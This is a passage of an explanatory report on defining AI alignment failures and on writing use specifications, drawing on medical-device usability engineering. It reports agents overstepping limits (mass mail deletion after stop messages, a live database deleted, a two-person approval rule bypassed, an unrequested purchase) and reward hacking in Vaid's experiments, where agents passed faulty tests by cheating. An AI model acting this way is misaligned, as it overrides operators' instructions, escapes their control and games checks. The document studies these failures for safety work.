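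If the summary included the instruction to clear out old mail but didn't mention waiting, Yue's agent was probably in the same position as the assistant with the apples. It was trying to do what she wanted but had lost the information about what that was. On Christiano's definition, this would not be an alignment failure. He expects an aligned AI to consider whether to ask before acting, and the agent had good reason to ask before deleting everything older than a week or so. But he also allows for honest mistakes about whether to ask.

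The deletions after the stop messages are harder to excuse, because an agent that reads "Stop don't do anything" has been told what its operator wants. If the model received those messages in time, the deletions that followed would probably count as misalignment even under the narrow definition. If the messages were stuck in a queue, the deletions wouldn't count, so the classification can depend on a detail of the messaging software.

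Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. Whether a system is aligned also depends on what counts as part of it. A LessWrong forum post, *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds* (2026), applies the definition to MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Faulty sensors indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down, as its designers had intended for a nose that really was too high, and two planes crashed. The post calls MCAS aligned but concedes that the plane as a whole, including its sensors, was not. Likewise, Yue's model may have been aligned while OpenClaw, which includes the compaction software, was not.

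A behavioural definition of alignment avoids the question of motive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Yue intended the agent to do nothing without her approval, and it deleted her mail. Under this definition, that is an alignment failure whatever the cause. The agent had behaved as intended with the toy inbox but did not with the real one, although nobody had retrained the model in between.

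It can be difficult to decide whose intentions count. Yue was both the user and the operator, but in the office example the receptionist's approval didn't reflect what the company wanted. For deployed systems, the behavioural definition works better with "operator" in place of "user".

Another difficulty is that the definition covers failures that the proposed remedy can't fix. Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then training the agent to maximize it. Such training might produce an agent that asks before deleting, or one that writes better summaries, but it can't restore an instruction lost from a particular conversation.

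The third position is about safety rather than alignment. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing emails, which can look just like ordinary ones. The malicious part is often the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write emails.

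This argument seems to fit the mailbox case very well, since the same agent was harmless in one inbox and destructive in another. But the essay is mostly about people misusing models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. The argument also doesn't conflict with Christiano's definition, so someone could accept both and say that Yue had an aligned model in an unsafe deployment.

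In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. The laboratory mailbox example supports his view, because restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions only from 30 to 13. Preventing deletions in the remaining 13 would have required something else, such as a better model or a lock on the delete command.

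### The case against a wider label

The best argument for keeping "alignment" narrow is that a wider label groups together problems with different remedies. Christiano considers a broader definition defensible, but dislikes it because it would include less urgent problems that are likely to need "totally different techniques". Researchers need to change how they train a model that has the wrong aims, whereas a programmer can fix software that cut an instruction out of the conversation. Calling both problems misalignment could send the mailbox problem to people who train models, even though the agent needed somewhere to store an instruction.

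An anonymous forum question, *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?*, describes an invented traffic jam. Seven collisions happen on an icy road, and a navigation app diverts cars onto a county road that can take 400 an hour. Because the app counts the diversions for each collision separately, it sends up to 400 cars an hour for each of the seven, and hundreds of people spend the night stuck in the snow. "Misaligned" is an odd word for this counting error. The app didn't do what its makers wanted, but the same is true of most software with bugs.

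Loose labels have already affected descriptions of the mailbox deletion. The OECD incident monitor entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose summary and classification are AI-generated, describes the agent as ignoring a critical safety rule. By Yue's account, the agent no longer had the rule. A developer who read only the entry might try to make the model more obedient, which wouldn't help it follow an instruction it had lost.

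This is a good argument for investigating causes, but a weaker one for restricting the term "alignment failure". The operator sees the behaviour first and usually learns the cause much later, if at all. Yue knew within minutes that her agent was acting against her wishes, and afterwards still hadn't fully worked out why. Calling such behaviour an alignment failure does no harm as long as nobody takes the label as an explanation, just as a doctor can call something a fever before knowing whether it needs antibiotics.

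The causes can also be hard to tell apart. In Salle and colleagues' benchmark runs, summaries gradually lost the rules against cheating, and some agents cheated. But the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in view, so the lost rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have contributed to the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

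The case for the narrow definition is strongest if a model's aims stay the same wherever people use it. The environment could then deprive the model of information or tools, but not change what it was trying to do. Experiments with groups of agents suggest that a model's aims sometimes do change with its environment.

### When surroundings change what an agent pursues

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Cheating meant passing the faulty test anyway, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

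Some agents worked alone, and others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label for whether the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
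| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning against it | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rates come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. The jump from 7% to 94% also isn't all due to the teammate's cheat. Agents in teams read a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence. But the sentence is also part of the agents' surroundings, and an operator might easily write a similar one without expecting harm.

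Unlike Yue's agent, these agents still had the rule, so a lost instruction can't explain their cheating. But there are other ways to fit the cheating into the narrow definition.

Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents take the "accepted" label as permission. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and changing only the label on an identical cheat had a large effect. If this explanation is right, the agents could be honestly mistaken about what the operator wants, like the assistant buying apples, because a rule against cheating and a system that accepts cheats give conflicting evidence.

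This can't be the full explanation, because 68% of agents in the audit still cheated after reading both the rule and a note that a teammate was penalised for breaking it. Those agents had little reason to think the operator approved.

Vaid also considers whether the record supplies a method, since every honest solution failed and the teammate's code showed a way to pass. An agent might have been after a passing score all along and only needed to see how to get it. In that case, the surroundings revealed the agent's aim rather than creating it. The experiments don't settle how much each explanation contributes. The result for the operator is similar either way, because the agent looks honest when tested alone and cheats in a team.

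The change mostly disappeared outside the conversation where it happened. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is what we would expect if the change came mainly from what the agent had just read, since the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) never changed.

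Whether an environment leads to cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, although the same surroundings led another model to cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. It is still unknown how often agents in ordinary use would start cheating without a planted example.

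These results support the behavioural position most, provided that people judge behaviour in the setting where the system will work. They also extend Narayanan and Kapoor's argument beyond misuse, to a kind of failure about which Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed less. The results are still consistent with Christiano's definition, because he could say that many of the cheating agents had stopped trying to do what the operator wanted. But then whether gpt-5.6-luna is aligned may depend on whether it works alone or in a team. By the narrow definition, a use-environment failure is an alignment failure if it leads the model to pursue something else, but not if it only hides an instruction from the model.

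## Describing who will use the system, where and with what

A company can't test an AI agent in realistic surroundings until someone has described those surroundings. Medical device makers do this first, in the use specification. IEC 62366-1 requires it to cover the medical condition the device is for, the patients, the part of the body the device acts on, the users, the use environment and the operating principle (how the device works).

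The rest of the process depends on this document. A tester, for example, can't recruit representative users without knowing whom they should represent.

A use specification can be short, but it has to be specific enough for a tester to reproduce the conditions it describes. "Clinical staff in a hospital" is too vague because it fits thousands of devices. If the specification says "a night nurse with six patients, in a room lit only from the corridor", the tester can recruit a nurse and turn off the room lights.

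### What goes into it

The FDA asks device makers to record who the users are, what they can do and how much training they will have. Some characteristics on its list are easy to forget, such as the illness the device is for, any other illnesses, reading ability, emotional state and willingness to learn a new device.

Users who are likely to make different mistakes belong in different groups. An adult who wears an insulin pump feels it vibrate, but the parent of a child who wears one may be asleep in another room and miss the vibration. The FDA also wants makers to consider people who are not supposed to use the device but foreseeably will, which might include a visitor who silences an alarm.

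The specification next lists the intended uses as observable tasks, and then describes the place of use. The FDA's examples of places include hospitals, homes, ambulances, isolation rooms and mass casualty events. Naming the place is not enough, because two homes can differ more than two hospitals do. The specification also needs to describe the light, noise, interruptions and pace of work, as well as any other equipment that shares the room, network or screen.

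The training entry should describe the training users will actually have received, because "trained users" might mean people who attended a ten-minute demonstration months earlier. The FDA warns that training depends on memory and that labels may not be at hand when someone needs them.

The IEC's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2016) advises makers to draft a description of who will use the device, where and with what, then analyse the users, tasks and environments before finalising it. The guidance includes a sample user profile and use-environment description. It recommends gathering the facts through observation, interviews, surveys, expert reviews, advisory panels and usability tests.

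### Watching the work where people do it

Contextual inquiry means observing people at work in their usual setting. As the FDA describes it, a researcher watches representative users work with a device that is already on the market and resembles the planned one. The researcher can ask what they are doing and why, either during the work or afterwards. This helps the researcher learn which steps are difficult or unsafe, how the surroundings affect the work, how heavy the workload is and how the work usually flows.

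Interviews are cheaper than visits and can cover events too rare to happen during one. People may also admit in private to shortcuts they would not mention in front of colleagues. But the FDA describes the results of interviews as perceptions, opinions, beliefs and attitudes, and people can be wrong about their own work. They leave out what has become routine and can't report what they don't know about.

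In the mailbox example, the receptionist will probably say, sincerely, that they check the agent's proposals. They won't mention the old mail filter if a predecessor set it up. Someone who sat at the front desk for a morning would see the receptionist approve forty proposals between two phone calls, and might notice messages moving when nobody had touched them.

Observation also misses things. People tend to work more carefully when a stranger is watching, and an observer who visits in the second week of the month won't see what happens at the end of it. An observer watching people use the old device can't see the problems that only the new one will cause, which was part of the trouble in Thailand.

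### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country has about 4.5 million people with the disease and only 200 retina specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. To meet the target, each specialist would have to screen about 13,500 patients a year. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and the results can take ten weeks. Google had a model that was more than 90% accurate and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

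In the field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They kept visiting for eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The designers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses lost time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image to the cloud, which was slow in several clinics because of poor internet connections. One nurse said of patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10".

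Rejecting a blurred picture is a reasonable precaution against a wrong diagnosis, but how much it burdens the patient depends on what happens next. At first, patients in the trial whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That could mean a long trip and lost wages, sometimes for someone whose eyes looked healthy to the nurse.

Many people who are referred for an eye exam don't go. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. The gap may differ for adults in Thailand, but it is a good reason to count a needless referral as more than an inconvenience.

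*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of the cases, while the specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. These figures alone don't show that the system was ready for any clinic in the country, because they don't measure how long patients spent in the waiting room and the study excluded people whose eyes the nurses could not photograph.

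Retinal Physician gives the share of rejected images in the Thai study as 8% to 39%. If that range reflects differences between clinics, which seems likely, a pilot at the best site would have missed most of the problem.

A few more lines in a specification would have covered the conditions that caused the trouble: the light in the room, the number of patients an hour, the upload speed and the distance to the nearest specialist. Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that the team should have studied the clinics' workflows before deployment, and that nurses and patients could have helped prevent the oversights.

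That is mostly right, but Okolo also notes that the researchers did fieldwork both before and after deployment. Watching nurses take photographs for a human specialist would have shown that the rooms were dim, but not that this mattered, because an experienced clinician can allow for a dark patch. A better check would have been to run a few hundred of the clinics' existing photographs through the model and count the rejections.

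The team's first remedy was to have eye specialists review the rejected pictures together with the patient's records, so that only patients who needed the trip had to make it. The model and the lighting stayed the same. The model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, and Google has licensed it to partners in India and Thailand.

### Diabetes alerts that a phone can silence

Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* notes that patients or surroundings may change after launch. If a device depends on a phone, its surroundings can change overnight.

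The FDA (2025) warned on 5 February that some people with glucose monitors, insulin pumps and similar devices were not getting or not hearing the alerts on their smartphones. Sometimes the phone was in "do not disturb" mode, or had put the app into "deep sleep" because nobody had opened it for a while. Wireless earphones or a car's audio system could change the volume of an alert or block it. An update to the phone's operating system could also cause trouble if the app did not support it. In some cases the missed alerts may have contributed to dangerously high or low blood sugar, and to deaths.

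The sensor and the pump could work perfectly through all of this. A specification that describes the use environment only as "the patient's smartphone" is accurate but nearly useless, because it leaves out the earphones, the car and the update.

The case also shows the weakness of interviews. The FDA noted in its press release that the reports came from users who thought they had set up their alerts. If an interviewer had asked them whether their alerts were on, they would have said yes. Observing them for a day with their own phones and cars would have worked better, though even that can't catch a later update.

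The FDA advised patients to turn off automatic system updates, confirm on the device maker's website that a new version is compatible, test the alerts after every change, and check the settings at least once a month. This is sensible advice for someone who already owns the device, but it makes the patient responsible for maintaining the use environment. If an alert stops working the day after a monthly check, the failure could go unnoticed for weeks. Patients who delay updates may also delay security fixes.

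The FDA is also working with device makers so that they test phone settings continuously. This is much better than leaving patients to discover problems one at a time, because a maker can test an update once for everybody. To do that, the maker needs a written record of who can change each part of the environment. Here that includes the patient and the company behind the phone's operating system, who can both make changes without the device maker's permission.

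### An antivirus scan during a heart procedure

The Merge Hemo system records and displays a patient's measurements while doctors thread a catheter through the blood vessels. On 8 February 2016, its screen went black during a procedure at an American hospital. *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* (Alder, 2016) reports that security software had stopped the computer from communicating with the monitor. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application, and the doctors then completed the procedure. The security software was scanning every hour, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

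The hospital had set its antivirus software to scan every file, although Merge's instructions said to skip patient data and medical images. Alder attributes the event to human error and credits the finding to an FDA investigation. But *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, from Becker's Hospital Review, shows that the FDA record is an event report the manufacturer filed, so the manufacturer, not the FDA, blamed the hospital.

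The manufacturer may well have been right about the setting, but a technician who installs antivirus software on hundreds of hospital computers may never open the manual for one heart monitor. The FDA counts people who install devices as users, so the technician's choice of setting fits the definition of a use error.

Seven weeks after the procedure, Merge wrote to customers of a different product, which stores images of the eye. An antivirus scan could mistake a newly captured image for an unwanted file and delete it permanently, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017). Up to 1,627 sites may have had the affected versions. The FDA listed the cause as "Software in the Use Environment".

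A use specification should describe the conditions at customers' sites, even when the manufacturer would prefer different ones. Merge wanted hospitals to have their antivirus software skip image files, but "Antivirus software may scan every file, every hour" describes a hospital that was already its customer. A tester could have installed that software and watched what happened. Antivirus software caused trouble for two of Merge's products, so it is hard to call a scan an unforeseeable condition.

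### What an AI specification has to add

An AI agent needs everything in a device's use specification, plus its deployment configuration:

| Condition | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Session length | How long the agent runs before a fresh start, on an ordinary day and on the busiest one |
| Memory limits | How much text the model can take in, what the software does when the history outgrows that, and which instructions survive |
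| Permissions | Everything the agent's account is able to do, including what nobody wants it to do |
| Connected tools | The programs the agent calls, and any others that act on the same files or messages |
| Other agents | Which agents share the workspace, and how much of their work this one can read |
| Approval steps | Who approves which actions, how many at a time, and what the screen shows them |
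| Stop command | Where a person can send it from, how it reaches the agent, and what happens to actions already under way |
| Changes | Who may alter any of these conditions, and who hears about it |

The permissions entry has to describe what the agent's account can do, rather than the agent's instructions. An agent told not to delete mail can still delete it if its account allows that.

The list should include other agents because seeing a teammate's accepted cheat can be enough to make an agent cheat, as in Vaid's experiments. It should also include the channel for the stop command, because in cases like the mailbox deletion of February 2026, stop messages sent from a phone had no effect.

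An agent that reads email also has more users than a glucose meter, because an email can contain instructions for the agent, while a blood sample can't contain instructions for the meter. Anyone who knows the email address can influence the agent, so the specification should count these people as users even though they have never seen the approval screen.

Session length matters partly because an AI system's safeguards may weaken over a long conversation, which a test made up of single messages would never find. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that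 goes against the safeguards.

The August statement is a poor guide to how today's models behave, because OpenAI has worked on the problem since then. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, based on scenarios chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It had also begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones that handled them more safely.

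Session length is still worth recording, because a long session can also trigger a summary that drops an instruction. If a specification gives only "long sessions", nobody can tell whether the tests ran long enough for the software to start summarising. "Ten hours, with the first summary at about two o'clock" gives the tester a specific target.

### Do general-purpose models have an intended use?

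One objection to a process that starts from the intended use is that it can't begin for a general-purpose model. The maker of a glucose meter can say what the device is for, but a general-purpose model can sort mail, write poems and debug software, and its developer can't list all the people and offices that will use it.

The objection is correct about models, but companies don't deploy a model by itself. Before an agent sorts mail, somebody has to connect it to a particular mailbox, give it an account and write its instructions, all of which can be described on one page. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that safety usually depends on where and how people use a model.

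The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea. It defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition in ISO 14971 mentions only human behaviour, so the Act's definition suits AI agents better. The Act's definition also makes it harder for a provider to describe the intended purpose so narrowly that every failure falls outside it.

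Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to assess the risks of the intended purpose and of foreseeable misuse. A mail sorter would probably not count as high-risk, so the company in the example would be using these definitions voluntarily. Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This seems fair, since the company that picks the new use is the one that knows what it is.

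The reply is less convincing for a chatbot that is open to everyone. Its users include students, programmers and people with chest pain, and no single page could describe them all. The developer could instead write a specification for each common use and for each use where a mistake could do serious harm, such as medical advice. People in the British trial of chatbots often left out important information, so "a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter" would have been a good first line for the medical specification. The developer will miss some uses and have to add them as they turn up.

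Even for a narrow deployment, no single party knows enough to write the whole page. The agent's developer knows when the software summarises the history, and the company knows how often the phone rings. Merge faced a similar gap and put its half of the information in the manual, leaving the hospital to read it. A developer would do better to give the company a form with only the technical lines filled in, and to refuse to switch the agent on until someone has completed the rest.

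### A specification for the mailbox agent

Here is what the company might have written before the agent started work, with invented numbers:

1. Use: The agent proposes whether each new message in the shared mailbox is urgent, routine or for the archive. It does not reply to messages or delete them.
2. Staff: Two receptionists approve the proposals, and agency temps fill in during holidays. The receptionists had a ten-minute demonstration. The temps get a printed sheet.
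3. Outsiders: Anyone with the address can send text that the model will read, including text that looks like an instruction.
4. Place and workload: The front desk, where the phone rings every five minutes or so. About 250 messages arrive on a normal day and 600 at the end of the month.
5. Other software: The spam filter, and an old rule in the mail program that moves any message with "statement" in the subject line before the agent sees it.
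6. Session and memory: The agent runs from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. On busy days the software summarises its history at about 2 p.m., and nobody has checked whether the instructions survive.
7. Permissions: The agent's account can read, move, delete and send mail, because the company copied it from a receptionist's account.
8. Other agents: The accounts department's invoice agent reads the same mailbox and archives invoices it believes are paid.
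9. Approval and stopping: The screen shows forty proposals with one "approve all" button. A stop message typed into the chat waits until the current batch has finished.
10. Changes: The office manager can edit the instructions, any receptionist can add a mail rule, and the agent's developer can update the model without notice.

Several of these lines are embarrassing, and whoever writes them will be tempted to describe the office as it ought to be. If line 7 said that the agent can only read and move mail, it would be false until someone changed the account, and a tester who believed it would have no reason to try a case in which the agent deletes something.

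Line 5 is the one that would have kept the supplier's final demand from being missed, if the demand's subject line was "Final statement of account". It is also the line the company was least likely to get from an interview, because somebody would have had to open the mail program's settings, or send a few test messages and notice that one never reached the agent.

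## Finding the use errors that could do harm

Once the company has described its front desk, it can ask what people there might do wrong and which of those errors could do harm. Steps 2 to 4 of the IEC's process cover these questions.

Without a taxonomy of errors, most people would list the errors they have already seen. Each category in a taxonomy prompts a question they might not have asked. Each taxonomy also misses cases that another covers. The older ones describe what a person did, while a newer one for AI agents describes what went wrong between the person and the agent.

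### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason, in his 1990 book *Human Error*, sorted errors by comparing what people did with what they meant to do. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, usually because the person's attention is elsewhere. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong.

A receptionist who means to click "skip" but clicks "approve all" has made a slip. One who stops to answer the phone and forgets to return to a flagged message has had a lapse. One who approves "archive" believing that archived mail goes to the accounts department has made a mistake.

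These errors need different fixes. Moving the buttons apart might help with the slip, but more training would do little, because the receptionist already knows which button is which. Someone who misunderstands "archive" would make the same error wherever the buttons were.

Mistakes are the hardest errors for the person making them to notice, because everything goes according to plan. Reason divided mistakes into two kinds. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit, such as archiving all mail from a no-reply address when a bank has used one to send a fraud warning. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no rule for the situation and has to reason from an incomplete understanding of the system.

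Reason treated deliberate rule-breaking separately, as violations. Approving forty proposals without reading them is a violation if the company told the receptionist to read each one. The same act is also a mistake if the receptionist has come to believe that the agent is always right. To classify the act, an investigator has to know what the receptionist was thinking, which the receptionist may not remember when asked.

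### Perception, cognition and action

The IEC's medical device standard includes a model of how a user and a device interact. Engineers who work with the standard commonly sort use errors by whether they occur when the user perceives what the device shows, understands it and decides what to do, or carries out the action.

Suppose the agent marks a message as doubtful. If the receptionist misses the mark because it is below the bottom edge of the screen, that is a perception error. If the receptionist sees the mark but thinks it means the agent has already resolved the doubt, that is a cognition error. If the receptionist understands the mark and means to press "hold" but presses "approve all", that is an action error.

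This scheme is more practical for a designer, because each stage involves a different part of the interface and the designer can ask the same questions about every task. But cognition is a very broad category. It includes both forgetting a step and making a bad plan, which Reason's scheme separates. It probably also accounts for most of the problems with AI systems, because people misread a chatbot's answer far less often than they read it correctly and believe it when they shouldn't.

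### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, deals directly with belief. It covers automation in general, with aviation prominent among its examples. The article defines "use" as choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on automation too much, with no bad intent implied, and "disuse" means relying on it too little, as when a pilot ignores an alarm that has often been false.

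Their last category, "abuse", is when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the automation. A company that makes a receptionist approve 250 proposals a day between phone calls is a fair example. Neither of the other schemes has a place for it, because both start from what the receptionist does.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies these categories to an invented AI assistant for air traffic controllers. The assistant recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule, but the controllers can't understand its recommendations in the time they have. After this has happened often enough, some controllers stop looking at the recommendations, which is disuse. Others accept them without understanding them, which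 is misuse.

The same flaw can lead some people to ignore an AI system and others to accept its proposals too readily. A company that sees staff ignoring the system might urge them to trust it more, when the actual problem is that nobody can understand its recommendations. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what people accept. This would be easy at the front desk, where a log could show that the receptionist approved forty proposals in three seconds.

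They also turn the four categories into a question about whether the user intends to use the output as the designer intended. This is a useful prompt, but it leaves out most of what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse, because a receptionist can intend to use the output properly and still have far too much work.

### Whether the device standard covers over-reliance

A doctor who misreads "2.5 mg" on a screen as "25 mg" has made a use error under any edition of the device standard. But a doctor who reads the screen correctly and follows bad advice has made a clinical decision, and the IEC's 2007 edition did not apply to "clinical decision-making relating to the use of a medical device". The IEC kept that sentence when it amended the standard in 2014, so over-reliance on AI advice fell largely outside the standard's process.

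The present edition seems to have dropped the exclusion of clinical decisions. The summary of the 2007 edition included a sentence about them, but the IEC's summary of the present edition's scope does not. Although a summary can omit things, this difference is reasonably good evidence. AAMI's *Medical devices—Part 1* (2020), the American adoption of the present text, also treats the loss of a device's clinical function as a possible result of use error, alongside physical hazards.

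Removing an exclusion still doesn't oblige anyone to study over-reliance. Whether following bad advice counts as a use error depends on what the maker expected the user to do. If the maker expected the doctor to check each recommendation and the doctor didn't, that fits the definition of a use error, because the doctor didn't act as the maker expected, the result surprised the doctor, and the device's bad advice wasn't the only cause. If the maker expected the doctor to follow the advice, the doctor used the device correctly and the device was wrong.

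A maker could write "the user verifies every recommendation" in the use specification, so that following bad advice always counts as the doctor's error. That expectation is reasonable only if doctors have the time and information to verify. If checking an answer takes as long as working it out from scratch, doctors who check every answer get no benefit from the product.

The committee responsible for the standard plans to leave the text unchanged until 2028, according to the IEC. Until then, makers of AI devices who want to cover over-reliance will have to use the definition of use error and an honest specification.

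### A taxonomy of breakdowns between people and agents

The older schemes all assume that a person does something and a machine responds. With an agent, the person may ask for something quite reasonable and the agent may then do something else. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built a taxonomy for this situation from 695 incidents. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who re-created the mailbox deletion.)

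The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents. They searched for agent products and agent-related words and tags, removed duplicates, and read the news reports behind 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in the interaction with people. Two researchers then described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds.

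They arrived at 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident can have more than one mode, and the counts below add up to 1,142, about 1.6 per incident. "Low" means the user took part in everything the agent contributed, as in a chat. "High" means the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: people don't know that it is an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
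| During interaction | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility: people can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control: people can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
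| When wrong | Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention: people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
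| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's current wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or tasks | 49 | 5 |

To check that the categories were clear, two of the researchers separately coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

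κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of incidents on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the correction is large when a mode is rare. Behavioural drift applied to 56 of the 695 incidents, or 8%. Two people who each gave that label to a random 8% of incidents would agree about 85% of the time, because both would usually leave it off. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. If drift was as common among the 139 incidents as in the full set, a kappa of 0.74 means the coders disagreed on only about five of the 139.

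That is good agreement. But the same two people had worked out the categories together over sixteen rounds, so other people with only the written definitions would probably agree less often.

### The person's act and the breakdown

In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. It is difficult to find a use error here, because the journalist didn't slip, forget anything or misread the screen. An investigator could say that he made a mistake about what the agent was able to do, but that is true of almost anyone surprised by software. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as a boundary violation, a category that describes what happened without requiring a fault in his request.

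The main difference between the two kinds of taxonomy is that a device taxonomy classifies the person's act, while the agent taxonomy classifies the breakdown between person and agent. A device engineer studying the mailbox deletion of February 2026 would look for what Summer Yue did wrong and find very little. Wang and colleagues list it as an intervention failure because her stop commands did not stop the agent.

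The agent taxonomy can also cover people who never used the agent. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't restore their place. That member had no contact with the agent and made no error.

But the agent taxonomy is less useful for explaining why people fail to notice things. "Failure goes undetected" would apply whether the receptionist skimmed a list, read it carefully but didn't know what a final demand was, or had a screen that never showed the demand. These cases need different remedies, and sorting them by perception and cognition separates them quickly. A company would do best to use both classifications, starting with the breakdown and then asking about any human act that contributed to it.

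Wang and colleagues found all 12 modes at both levels of autonomy. They conclude that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails more than it prevents failures. They also think an approval step isn't enough, because the agent can skip it or people can approve everything without looking. The incidents include Replit's coding agent deleting a live database during a freeze and Amazon's Kiro bypassing a rule that required two people's approval.

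The finding about the 12 modes is weaker than it sounds because it depends on just six low-autonomy incidents in one category and five high-autonomy incidents in another. The researchers also developed the categories from a collection in which 65% of the incidents were low-autonomy, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the high-autonomy incidents needed no new category. Finding a mode at both levels doesn't show how often it occurs at each, so less autonomy might still prevent many failures.

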